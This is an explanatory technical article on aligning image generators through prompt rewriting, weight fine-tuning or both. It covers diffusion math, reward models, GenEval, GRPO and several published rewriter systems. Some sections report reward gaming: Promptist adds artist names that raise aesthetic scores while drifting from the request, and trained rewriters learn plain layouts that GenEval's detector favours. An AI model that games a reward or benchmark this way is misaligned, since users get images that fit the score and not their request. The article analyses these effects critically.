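# Aligning image generators by changing the prompt, the model weights, or both

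## Image generators, rewards and the three things that can be optimised

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs that start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Aligning a generator means bringing its images closer to what people want, such as the right number of objects, the colours the user named, readable lettering and visual appeal.

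Developers can align an image generator by changing the text it receives, its weights (the learned numbers inside it), or both. To change the text, they usually put a prompt rewriter, a language model that turns the user's prompt into another prompt, in front of the generator. In *Preference alignment on diffusion models*, a survey first released in February 2025, Wu, Si and colleagues call these three options the textual, visual and multimodal targets.

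### From a prompt to a picture

A text encoder first cuts a prompt, such as "a photo of a red bench and a blue umbrella", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into a list of vectors. The CLIP encoder, which Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev all use, takes 77 tokens and drops the rest. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that CLIP therefore loses the ends of many rewritten prompts, and that the lost endings mostly concern style.

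The generator then draws its starting noise, an array of random numbers. In most systems this array is in a compressed "latent" space, smaller than the final picture, and a separate decoder turns the finished array into pixels. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), working in this smaller space reduced computation enough to make text-to-image models practical. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, which is why users run a prompt more than once.

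To learn how to remove noise, a diffusion model trains on images to which its developers have added some. If $x_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$, the step number and the encoded prompt, and has to guess the noise. Training lowers the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2$ over a very large number of captioned images.

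Generation runs the process backwards. At each step the network's guess gives an estimate of the clean image, and the sampler mixes that estimate with a little less noise than before:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{a_t}},\qquad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

This is the deterministic form of the sampler. An older form adds a little fresh noise at every step as well.

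Flow matching replaces the square roots with a straight line. With $t$ now running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise),

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon ,$$

and the network learns the velocity along that line, $v=\epsilon-x_0$, again by squared error. To generate, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the velocity: $x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$. Suppose one number in the array should end at 0.8 and its starting noise is −0.4. The velocity is −1.2; half a step moves the number to 0.2 and the second half brings it to 0.8. Real sampling needs more steps because the network does not know the destination. At the start any picture fits the noise, so its best guess is an average over all the pictures that suit the prompt, and the guess settles on one picture only as the noise falls. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model that serves as the test bed in many alignment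 experiments, takes 40 steps by default, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, report. Readers who go to the papers should know that the clock has no agreed direction: *OP-GRPO* (2026) puts the noise at $t=0$.

### Turning human judgement into a number

Both training losses are squared errors over every number in the array. An umbrella that fills a twentieth of the picture accounts for roughly a twentieth of the error, and its colour for less than that, though the colour may be what the user cares about most. Even a model that fit the training data perfectly would reproduce its flaws, including careless captions and dull photographs. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, describe such losses as surrogates that often diverge from perceptual quality and semantic accuracy. Prompts add to the problem, because new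 users tend to write short, vague ones, while generators often learn from long, detailed captions.

The shortfall was large when researchers first measured it systematically. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested the open models of the time on simple templated prompts. The best scores were 15% of images correct for two objects in a stated position and 35% for two objects with two stated colours. For a red bench and a blue umbrella, typical errors include swapping the colours and letting the blue leak into the background.

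To train against errors like these, developers need a score for each image. One source is a reward model, a network that rates an image, usually together with its prompt, to approximate human judgement. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are among the best known. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the web app that collected PickScore's training data. A user writes a prompt, receives two images and picks one. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports more than 500,000 such comparisons in the first public version of the data.

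The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues set out. It takes the probability that people prefer image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ for prompt $c$ to be

$$P(x^w \succ x^l)=\sigma\big(R(x^w,c)-R(x^l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning, and equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a PickScore value has no meaning on its own. PickScore also combines the match with the prompt and the look of the picture into one number, so a rise does not show which of the two improved. The LAION aesthetic predictor, another common scorer, does not use the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) notes, so a good-looking picture of the wrong object gets no lower a score.

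GenEval instead checks whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. It has 553 prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. For the bench and the umbrella, an object detector looks for both objects. The program then crops each one out, paints its background grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour name. The image scores 1 if everything in the prompt is there and 0 otherwise. The benchmark averages these scores within each task and then across the six tasks. A softer score can help in training, because when every image scores 0, the scores don't show which ones came close. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit, so that an image with three cups earned 0.75 when the prompt asked for four.

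In 2023 GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. It has since become less reliable. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements on eight generators and found that GenEval's detector, trained on ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, now fails many images that people accept. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% by GenEval and 93.1% by human vote. Rewriting the prompts raised the human score to 96.7%, which leaves the benchmark little room to distinguish between good generators.

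Two later papers also question GenEval's accuracy. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, acting as a second judge, accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) gives GenEval scores (0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 0.87 for Qwen-Image) only for reference, because its developers find them too far from human preference. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but the human study does not depend on it. A generator trained on GenEval's verdicts can therefore raise its score both by placing objects correctly more often and by drawing them in the plain manner that the detector recognises, so high scores from such training need to be checked with a second measure. Kamath and colleagues built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2, whose 800 prompts combine three to ten elements each. The best of the eight generators tested got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts.

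### One objective, maximised in three ways

Let $c$ be the user's prompt, $c'$ the text that reaches the generator, and $x$ the image. A rewriter with parameters $\phi$ produces $c'$ from $c$, and a generator with weights $\theta$ produces $x$ from $c'$. The quantity to raise is the expected reward:

$$J(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim q_\phi(\cdot|c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot|c')}\big[R(x,c)\big].$$

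This means taking a user's prompt, rewriting it, drawing an image, scoring the image, and averaging the scores over many repetitions. The score compares the image with $c$, the original request. If it used the rewritten prompt $c'$ instead, a rewriter could reduce the bench and the umbrella to "a photo of a bench" and get a full score for an easier picture.

With $\theta_0$ for the generator's original weights, the three targets are

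$$\text{textual: }\max_{\phi} J(\phi,\theta_0)\qquad \text{visual: }\max_{\theta} J(\theta)\ \text{ with } c'=c\qquad \text{multimodal: }\max_{\phi,\theta} J(\phi,\theta).$$

Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial generator has no access to the weights $\theta$, so they can optimise only the prompt. Choosing between targets requires access to the weights.

The best joint solution earns at least as much reward as the best solution that changes only the prompt or only the weights, because a joint search can leave either one unchanged (as long as the rewriter can return a prompt as it was). This guarantee is weak because it covers only $R$ on the training prompts and assumes a perfect search. People may not like the images any better, and with a fixed budget, training both the rewriter and the generator may do worse than training one.

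Since $R$ is only a stand-in, pushing it as high as it will go can ruin the images. The common safeguard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the trained model's outputs away from those of the original. For the generator the objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen original and $\beta$ sets the price. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the trained model's own samples, of the logarithm of how much more probable each sample has become. It is zero when the two models behave identically. For flow-matching models with some randomness in each step it comes down to something simple, a weighted squared distance between the velocities that the two networks predict from the same noisy input. A rewriter can carry the same penalty, with the original language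 model as its reference.

When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, measured image quality held up, but the pictures for a given prompt became nearly identical. They found that stopping the training early was no substitute for the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the model reached the same high reward without losing image quality, though more slowly.

Some methods learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which is derived by rearranging the same penalised objective, so the three-way split applies to it too.

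### Scoring images against their own group

Many of the experiments on all three targets use one algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning in language models. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs, and each complete sample is a rollout. A score of 0.6 means little until one knows whether the prompt was easy or hard. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a second network to predict the reward to expect. GRPO saves that network. It draws a group of $G$ samples for the same prompt and compares each with the group:

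$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of sample $i$. Suppose the generator draws the bench and the umbrella four times and GenEval's check returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Image | What it shows | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
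| 1 | red bench, blue umbrella | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | blue bench, red umbrella | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | red bench, no umbrella | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | red bench, blue umbrella | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training then makes the steps that led to images 1 and 4 more probable and the steps that led to images 2 and 3 less probable. All denoising steps of an image get the same advantage, whether or not they caused its success or failure.

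The ±1 figures assume the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by $G-1$ gives ±0.87. The mix of rewards matters more. If all four images succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt; implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. If only one of the four succeeds, its advantage is +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

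The update itself works with a ratio $\rho$, the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the sample. For each step, training raises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change the model too much based on one batch. With $\kappa=0.2$, making a good step more probable no longer improves the objective once its probability has risen by 20%. The ratio needs a probability for every step, which the deterministic flow-matching sampler does not provide because its path is fixed once it has drawn the starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues solved this by adding noise to each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged.

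The calculation is the same when the policy is a rewriter, except that the group consists of rewritten prompts, and each prompt gets the reward of the image generated from it.

Groups take a lot of computation because every reward requires a finished picture. *Flow-OPD* (2026), which follows the Flow-GRPO set-up on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, uses groups of 24 and cuts sampling during training to 10 steps, from the 40 used at test time. One prompt still needs at least 240 passes through the network before any learning. A combined run on several rewards took about 50 hours on 32 GPUs.

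Updating all the weights would add to that bill, so the developers of *Flow-OPD*, like many others, train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to the weights. A layer's weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and the layer computes with

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA ,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that meet in a dimension of only $r$, the rank. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000, which has four million entries, a LoRA of rank 32 trains 128,000 numbers, about 3%. *Flow-OPD* uses rank 32 with the scale $\alpha$ at 64. Someone who removes the add-on has the original generator back. A LoRA still counts as a change to the generator, and a method that trains one on the image model belongs to the visual target.

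### The classification by modality

Wu and colleagues classify alignment methods by how they draw samples, how they train, where their feedback comes from, and which modality they optimise. The last category has three targets. A method with a textual target optimises the prompt or its encoding and leaves the image model unchanged. One with a visual target updates the diffusion model, and one with a multimodal target optimises the text and image sides together. These definitions come from the February 2025 version of the paper. *Computer Science Review* put the article online in February 2026, with an abstract that covers optimisation techniques, applications and open problems but does not mention modality.

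Other authors divide the field differently. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) classifies methods by type of feedback and fine-tuning technique. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) separates methods that train the model from methods that adjust part of the input during generation. Liu, Liu and colleagues count five families, four of which are ways of training the generator. Classifying methods by technique helps explain how an update works but gives little information about which part of the system it changes. The modality axis identifies that part. A single technique can fall into more than one of its categories, since GRPO can train a rewriter, a generator or both. Some methods are hard to place on this axis, including tuned text encoders, layout planners and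 searches over the starting noise.

Wu and colleagues also claim that methods which optimise text and image together produce more cohesive outputs. The extra freedom of a joint search guarantees only a reward at least as high as that from optimising either alone, which does not show that the images are more cohesive. A fair test would use the same generator, reward and amount of computation for all three targets, and then have people judge the images.

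## Rewriting the prompt while the generator stays fixed

Anyone who can send prompts to a generator can try to improve their wording. Most automated systems train a language model to rewrite prompts, so the search for good wording happens once, during training. Others train nothing and search for better wording for each request, which can require generating more than a thousand images.

### Promptist and the two-stage recipe

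*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that many prompt rewriters still use. Its rewriter, Promptist, first learned to imitate skilled users' prompts and then improved by trial and error.

For the first stage, the researchers collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a website of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. Most consist of a description followed by modifiers such as an art style or an artist's name, as in "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". To approximate what an ordinary user might have typed, they cut off the modifiers, kept a random few of them, or had an OpenAI language model rephrase the prompt in plain English. They made four short versions of each long prompt, which gave 360,000 pairs. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million parameters,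 to turn the short version into the long one.

The second stage used reinforcement learning (PPO) and needed only the short prompts. For each user prompt $c$ the rewriter proposed a new prompt $c'$, Stable Diffusion drew three images from it, and the rewriter received the average of

$$R=\big[g_{\text{aes}}(x')-g_{\text{aes}}(x)\big]+\min\big(20\,g_{\text{CLIP}}(c,x')-5.6,\;0\big)-\eta\log\frac{q_\phi(c'|c)}{q_{\text{SFT}}(c'|c)} ,$$

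where $x$ is an image from the user's prompt and $x'$ an image from the rewrite. The first bracket is the gain in aesthetic score. The second term measures relevance, as the CLIP similarity between the new image and the user's original words. It is zero once the similarity reaches 0.28, and it falls by 0.2 for every 0.01 below that. The last term, with $\eta=0.2$, is the usual penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. Relevance can therefore cost the rewriter points but never earn any, and above the threshold only looks count.

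On real user prompts from the DiffusionDB collection, rewriting raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, compared with 5.87 for the users' own modifiers. CLIP similarity fell from 0.28 to 0.26. On those averages, the formula subtracts 0.4 for the lower similarity and adds 0.79 for the higher aesthetic score, so the overall reward rose. Three annotators generally found the images from rewritten prompts more pleasing than those from the short ones, with a smaller margin over prompts that people had engineered by hand. Reinforcement learning helped most on prompts unlike those in the Lexica collection, raising the reward gain on plain photo captions from 0.28 to 0.48.

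Promptist mostly appended style words. To "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" it added "digital Art", the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and a reference to ArtStation, a site where artists show their work. Hao and colleagues noticed that most of the Lexica prompts name an artist, which pulls the output towards artwork and away from realistic photographs. For a user who wanted a photograph of the rabbit, the added words would have made the result worse while still raising the aesthetic score.

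### A rewriter trained on 24 kinds of error

Later rewriters are designed to get the content right. In *PromptEnhancer*, for example, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to rewrite prompts for the company's own generator, HunyuanImage 2.1.

The training data came from 3.26 million images. A captioning model wrote short descriptions of them, which stood in for user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each description into several detailed prompts. It also wrote a chain of thought, or reasoning that leads from the short prompt to the long one. It wrote this reasoning after seeing the finished rewrite, with instructions not to reveal it. An automatic filter then removed rewrites that had changed the meaning or lost information, which cut a million examples to 611,921. Finally, professional annotators compared images made from the competing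 rewrites and kept the best rewrites. This left 485,119 triplets of user prompt, reasoning and rewrite, from which the language model learned to produce the reasoning and rewrite when given the user prompt.

A rewriter trained only to imitate Gemini writes fluent long prompts, but its training included no feedback on which of them HunyuanImage can draw. The second stage adds that feedback through a reward model called AlignEvaluator, which was trained on images scored on 24 points where generators tend to fail. These include negation (a bowl of noodles with no scallions), pronouns (a ball breaks a table "because it was made of metal"), counts, facial expressions, likeness (a lake shaped like a guitar) and text placement.

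Training then used about 50,000 new prompts and GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm from the previous section. For each prompt, the rewriter wrote eight versions, the frozen generator drew an image from each, and AlignEvaluator scored every image against the user's original prompt. One pass over the prompts requires about 400,000 images, and the published settings are inconsistent about whether there was one pass or ten.

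Accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on average and improved in 20 of the 24 categories. The largest gains were in similarity relations (17.3 points), counterfactual scenes (17.2) and counting (15.0). Accuracy fell slightly for the layout of text (0.7) and for interactions without contact, such as one person looking at another (0.9). A plain mean of the category changes would be at least 5.4 points, so the 5.1-point average may be weighted by the number of prompts.

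These figures come from Wang and colleagues' own benchmark of 6,687 English and Chinese prompts. The benchmark uses the same 24 headings as the reward model, which gives a rewriter trained under them an advantage. The experiment also compares rewritten prompts only with unrewritten ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a language model would have achieved without the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe their rewriter as universal, but they tested it on one generator.

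### Untrained rewriters often make things worse

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RePrompt*, did include that comparison. (This is a different Wu from the survey's.) They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model less than half the size of Tencent's, to reason about a scene before writing the new prompt. Half of its image reward came from ImageReward and half from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that judged whether the picture matched the request. The rewriter also gained a point if its formatting was correct and lost one if it wasn't. It gained or lost another point depending on whether the prompt was between 15 and 77 tokens long. The upper limit kept CLIP from cutting off the end. With groups of only four rewrites, training took about six hours on eight GPUs.

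FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 on GenEval with the original prompts and 0.76 with RePrompt's. Scores for two-object and colour prompts rose a little, but about two thirds of the improvement came from position, where the score rose from 0.18 to 0.62. A generator has few photographs of a dog above a cow to imitate, for example. RePrompt's version of that prompt put the dog in mid-air and specified a high-angle shot, which made the odd arrangement plausible.

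Language models without this training had mixed effects. GPT-4 raised the overall score to 0.72 but lowered the counting score from 0.75 to 0.68, and DeepSeek-R1 lowered it to 0.56. A longer description probably gives the generator more to draw, which makes it more likely to get the number of objects wrong. After training, RePrompt scored 0.77 on counting, so it had mainly learned to avoid this drop. Its overall score was 0.69 with supervised training alone, 0.72 with reinforcement learning alone, and 0.76 with both.

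The rewriter trained with FLUX.1-dev also improved generators it had not been trained with. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 0.69 to 0.75 and PixArt-Σ from 0.54 to 0.62. But the training prompts used GenEval's six sentence templates with a different set of everyday objects, so part of the GenEval gain comes from training on similar prompts. On T2I-CompBench, which has more varied prompts, the spatial score for FLUX.1-dev still rose from 0.25 to 0.33, while the texture score did not change. Rewriting added about ten seconds to the twenty that FLUX needed to generate an image.

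In *APE*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how small a useful rewriter can be. Their single-agent version rewrites the prompt in one pass. Putting an untrained Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters in front of Z-Image-turbo lowered PickScore from 23.05, the score for the users' own prompts, to 22.23. Training the rewriter on PickScore with GRPO raised it to 23.22. Training on three rewards at once improved PickScore and HPS, which estimate how appealing people find an image. The third reward, CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the prompt, recovered from 0.252 to 0.281, just under the 0.283 of the unrewritten prompts.

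For complicated requests, APE divides the rewriting among several agents. A router selects which aspects of the prompt need work, such as the background, the lighting or the subject's appearance. A specialised rewriter expands each one, and a composer combines the results into one prompt. The agents first learned to imitate 10,000 examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then trained with a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately before adding them.

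On the short prompts of UniGenBench, the four-billion-parameter version raised Z-Image-turbo's score from 0.69 to 0.84 and Qwen-Image-2512's from 0.75 to 0.85. Before training, the same language model had lowered FLUX.2-klein-9B's score from 0.81 to 0.48. On Z-Image-turbo, one untrained agent scored 0.722. Dividing the work among agents raised the score to 0.772, imitation raised it to 0.823, and reinforcement learning added the least, bringing it to 0.836. Long prompts left much less to gain because they already contained most of the detail a rewriter would add. Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 0.887 to 0.892, and FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 0.879 to 0.864.

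Rewriting can go wrong in even more ways in image editing, because an instruction such as "remove the tiger" is already complete. An untrained model rewrote "Extract the motorcycle from the image" as an instruction to remove the motorcycle. Huang and colleagues therefore let the router pass an instruction through unchanged. On the ImgEdit benchmark, the trained agents raised FLUX.2-klein-4B's score from 3.85 to 4.15, mostly because of extraction tasks, where the score rose from 1.94 to 3.58. Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewriting in one step, reached 4.38 overall, but splitting its work among several agents lowered the score back to 3.85. Dividing the work therefore helps a weak rewriter more reliably than a strong one.

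### Which words get the credit

All these systems assign a single score to a rewrite of perhaps a hundred words. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage equally to every token, whether it belongs to "four handbags" or to a phrase about soft light. Scoring each phrase separately would require many more images.

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a cheaper way to distribute the update. Their rewriter marks the boundaries between phrases as it writes. During training they check how far the probability of each phrase has moved since the older copy of the rewriter that produced it. For a phrase $s$ with tokens $T_s$,

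$$b_s=\frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t\in T_s}\log\frac{q_\phi(t)}{q_{\text{old}}(t)},\qquad v_s=\operatorname{clip}\big(e^{\beta b_s},\,0.8,\,1.2\big).$$

They rescale the weights $v_s$ to average 1 over the rewrite, then multiply the advantage by these weights. Suppose a rewrite has an advantage of +0.5 and consists of two equally long phrases, one about a red bench with weight 1.2 and one about a blue umbrella with weight 0.8. Each token in the first phrase receives an advantage of +0.6, and each token in the second receives +0.4.

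These weights record where the rewriter has already changed. They don't measure how a phrase affected the picture, so SCOPE can't detect whether an umbrella came out blue because of its phrase. SCOPE does keep the words of a phrase together, so that "blue" and "umbrella" change at the same rate.

Keeping them together seems to help. The table shows GenEval scores from Jiao and colleagues, who trained an eight-billion-parameter rewriter for each of three frozen generators.

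| Generator | Original prompt | RePrompt | Plain GRPO | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The RePrompt scores in the first two rows come from its own paper, where Stable Diffusion 3 started from 0.69, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. On Qwen-Image, the researchers repeated RePrompt's training and got a worse result than with no rewriting, so a training method that helped the generators of 2024 can hurt a stronger one.

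Replacing the phrase boundaries with random ones lowered the Qwen-Image score to 0.86, and using fixed windows of three tokens gave 0.87, both below plain GRPO. Marking the phrases without reweighting them gave 0.90. These controls are good evidence that phrases are the right unit, though the theoretical explanation of why the weights work is weak.

The size of the gains is less certain because the training reward came from the same evaluation models that GenEval and T2I-CompBench use for their final scores. The test prompts were new, but a rewriter can still learn to ask for the plain, well-separated objects that GenEval's ageing detector recognises. One of its rewrites places four handbags in a neat row, each on a white pedestal, which is a sensible way to get the number right but not a picture that many people asking for four handbags have in mind.

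Each group in SCOPE contains seven rewrites and the user's own prompt. All eight images start from the same noise, so differences in score come from the wording alone. When the original prompt does badly, each rewrite's advantage is its improvement over the original.

### A short prompt and its rewrite

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a trained rewriter expands a user's prompt. A Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO turns "a photo of a green hot dog" into a prompt of more than a hundred words. The contents of the rewrite are sorted below by how they relate to the request.

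| Relation to the request | Contents of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Asked for | a photograph, one hot dog, the colour green |
| Makes the request clearer | the sausage itself has a green hue |
| Normally part of a hot dog | a bun, here crisp and golden-brown |
| Never asked for | a white plate, grill marks, green relish, lettuce, a slice of tomato, melted cheddar, a kitchen counter, light from a window, a warm and casual mood |

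The phrase about the sausage is the useful part of the rewrite because it specifies where the colour goes. Green hot dogs are rare in photographs, so a generator given only the short prompt may draw an ordinary one or put the green somewhere else.

The rewriter made up everything in the last row. Some invention is unavoidable, because a photograph needs a background, and if the prompt does not name one, the generator will produce one from the starting noise. But the rewriter's choices apply to every image generated from the rewritten prompt. A user who runs the short prompt four times may see four settings, while the long prompt specifies a kitchen each time. The rewriter also added tomato and cheese, which a picture of a hot dog does not need.

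The usual rewards do not penalize such additions. GenEval checks for a green hot dog, and the lettuce does not affect its score. PickScore compares the image with the user's seven-word prompt, which a well-lit kitchen does not contradict. If people in the training data tended to choose richer pictures, the tomato may even raise the score. Developers also add their own defaults. Wang and colleagues, for example, instructed Gemini to keep the subject's colours, sizes and positions, and to assume a photographic style when the user has not mentioned one. Such additions differ from drift, where the rewrite contradicts something the user said.

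### Searching for a prompt at generation time

A trained rewriter makes one guess and has no opportunity to see the picture. The alternative is to try many prompts for the request at hand and keep the best. With $G(c',\epsilon)$ for the image that the generator draws from prompt $c'$ and starting noise $\epsilon$, the search looks for

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c'}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R\big(G(c',\epsilon_i),\,c\big),$$

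among rewrites that keep the user's meaning. Averaging over several noise samples matters because a mediocre prompt can produce one lucky image.

Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used a language model to run this search. Their system, OPT2I, gives the model the user's prompt and a list of earlier revisions with their scores, and instructs it to write better ones. The generator makes images from the new prompts, a scorer rates the images, and the system adds the prompts and scores to the list and repeats the process. No weights change, so the language model learns only from the list. The average score dipped in the first rounds, because the model had few scored prompts to work from, and then rose.

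The gain was larger with DSG, which turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions about the image, than with a coarser score based on CLIP. With DSG, the best revised prompt improved on the original by less than 17% and the average revision by less than 5%. Mañas and colleagues also cite Promptist's results as evidence that optimising prompts mainly for looks makes the images match the request less well.

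OPT2I's instructions to the language model describe what the scorer measures, so someone has to write new instructions for each new scorer. That is impractical when the reward is one user's taste. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, found that a similar search needed roughly twice as many prompts to reach the same score without such a description. Their system, RATTPO, has the language model work out a description itself.

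The first round consists of eight paraphrases of the user's prompt. In each later round, the language model reads the 16 best and 16 worst prompts so far and proposes four hypotheses about what the scorer favours, for instance that it rewards precise lighting. The model then writes two new prompts for each hypothesis. The generator draws ten images from every prompt, and the system adds their average score to the history. After 20 rounds, the system returns the best of its 160 prompts, having generated 1,600 images for a single request.

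To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave OPT2I the same budget and language model, and scored every returned prompt on ten fresh noise samples. The generator was SDXL-Turbo, which produces an image in one step. ImageReward scores general preference, and DSG scores how well the image matches the prompt. ViPer uses examples of images a person liked and disliked to predict whether that person will like a new one.

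| Method | Prompts tried | ImageReward | DSG | ViPer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own prompt | none | 0.813 | 0.475 | 0.497 |
| Promptist, best of 16 outputs | 16 | 1.092 | 0.552 | 0.533 |
| Paraphrase and keep the best | 160 | 1.062 | 0.617 | 0.592 |
| OPT2I, aimed at DSG | 160 | 0.827 | 0.643 | 0.478 |
| RATTPO | 160 | 1.191 | 0.650 | 0.694 |

OPT2I did well on the score it was optimizing but gained almost nothing on the others. RATTPO scored highest in every column, and with only 80 prompts it beat the final result of every other method that had no description of the reward. When RATTPO searched for prompts for one ViPer user, that user's predicted liking rose by 0.197, while the other nine users' rose by 0.021, so it was adapting to that user and not just finding a style that everyone likes.

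Paraphrasing, which rewords the prompt 160 times and keeps the best version without learning from the scores, achieves about four fifths of RATTPO's gain on DSG and two thirds on ImageReward. The final scores use fresh noise, so lucky images cannot explain these gains. Generators are sensitive to wording in ways that are hard to predict, and much of the benefit of a search comes from trying many wordings. Inferring what raises the score helps most for individual taste, where paraphrasing achieves only about half of the gain.

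The search still needs a safeguard against changing the user's request. RATTPO instructs the language model to preserve the prompt's meaning, and a second model compared the returned prompts with the originals and found no contradictions. This check allows added details. For example, "A car drives on a road" became a cream-coloured classic car among olive trees and lavender fields, which passed because the original didn't specify the car's colour or the scenery.

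### Collecting rewriting rules

RATTPO discards what it has learned after each request, so the next user's request requires generating another 1,600 images. *PEvolve* (2026) describes a search whose results carry over to later requests. It leaves all weights frozen and improves a library of written rules that a language model consults whenever it rewrites a prompt. A router selects up to six rules relevant to the request, the language model applies them, and the generator produces one image.

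The library grows in rounds. Each round covers 40 training requests, with four prompts for each, and produces 160 images. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores the images, and another language model notes what went right or wrong in each one. That second model then compares the four attempts at each request to see which wording worked, and compares different requests to find shared problems. Finally, it proposes two to four changes to the rules.

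A rule drawn from a few cases may be too narrow or too broad, so the system tests it before accepting it. It writes 20 new requests to which the rule should apply, generates four images for each, and revises the rule if the results are poor. Each test requires 80 images, and the system tests at most two versions of a rule. It then runs the revised library on 200 validation requests and replaces the current library if the revised one scores higher than the average of the two best scores so far. This threshold is slightly below the best score because a library can set a record by chance, and requiring later libraries to beat that record would block real improvements.

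So a round can use up to 1,000 images. Training lasts at least ten rounds. Ten rounds use at least 3,600 images without any tests of individual rules, and fewer than about 10,000 with all of those tests. RATTPO would use that many images on two to six requests.

The main experiment used Tencent's Hy-Image-3.5-preview and 600 test requests for each of three tasks. The general-object task covers counting, attributes, negation and similar constraints, and the knowledge task requires the system to work out what to draw.

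| Task | No rewriting | Starting rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 64.8 | 80.7 | 88.8 |
| General objects | 48.4 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Knowledge | 33.0 | 66.7 | 72.2 |

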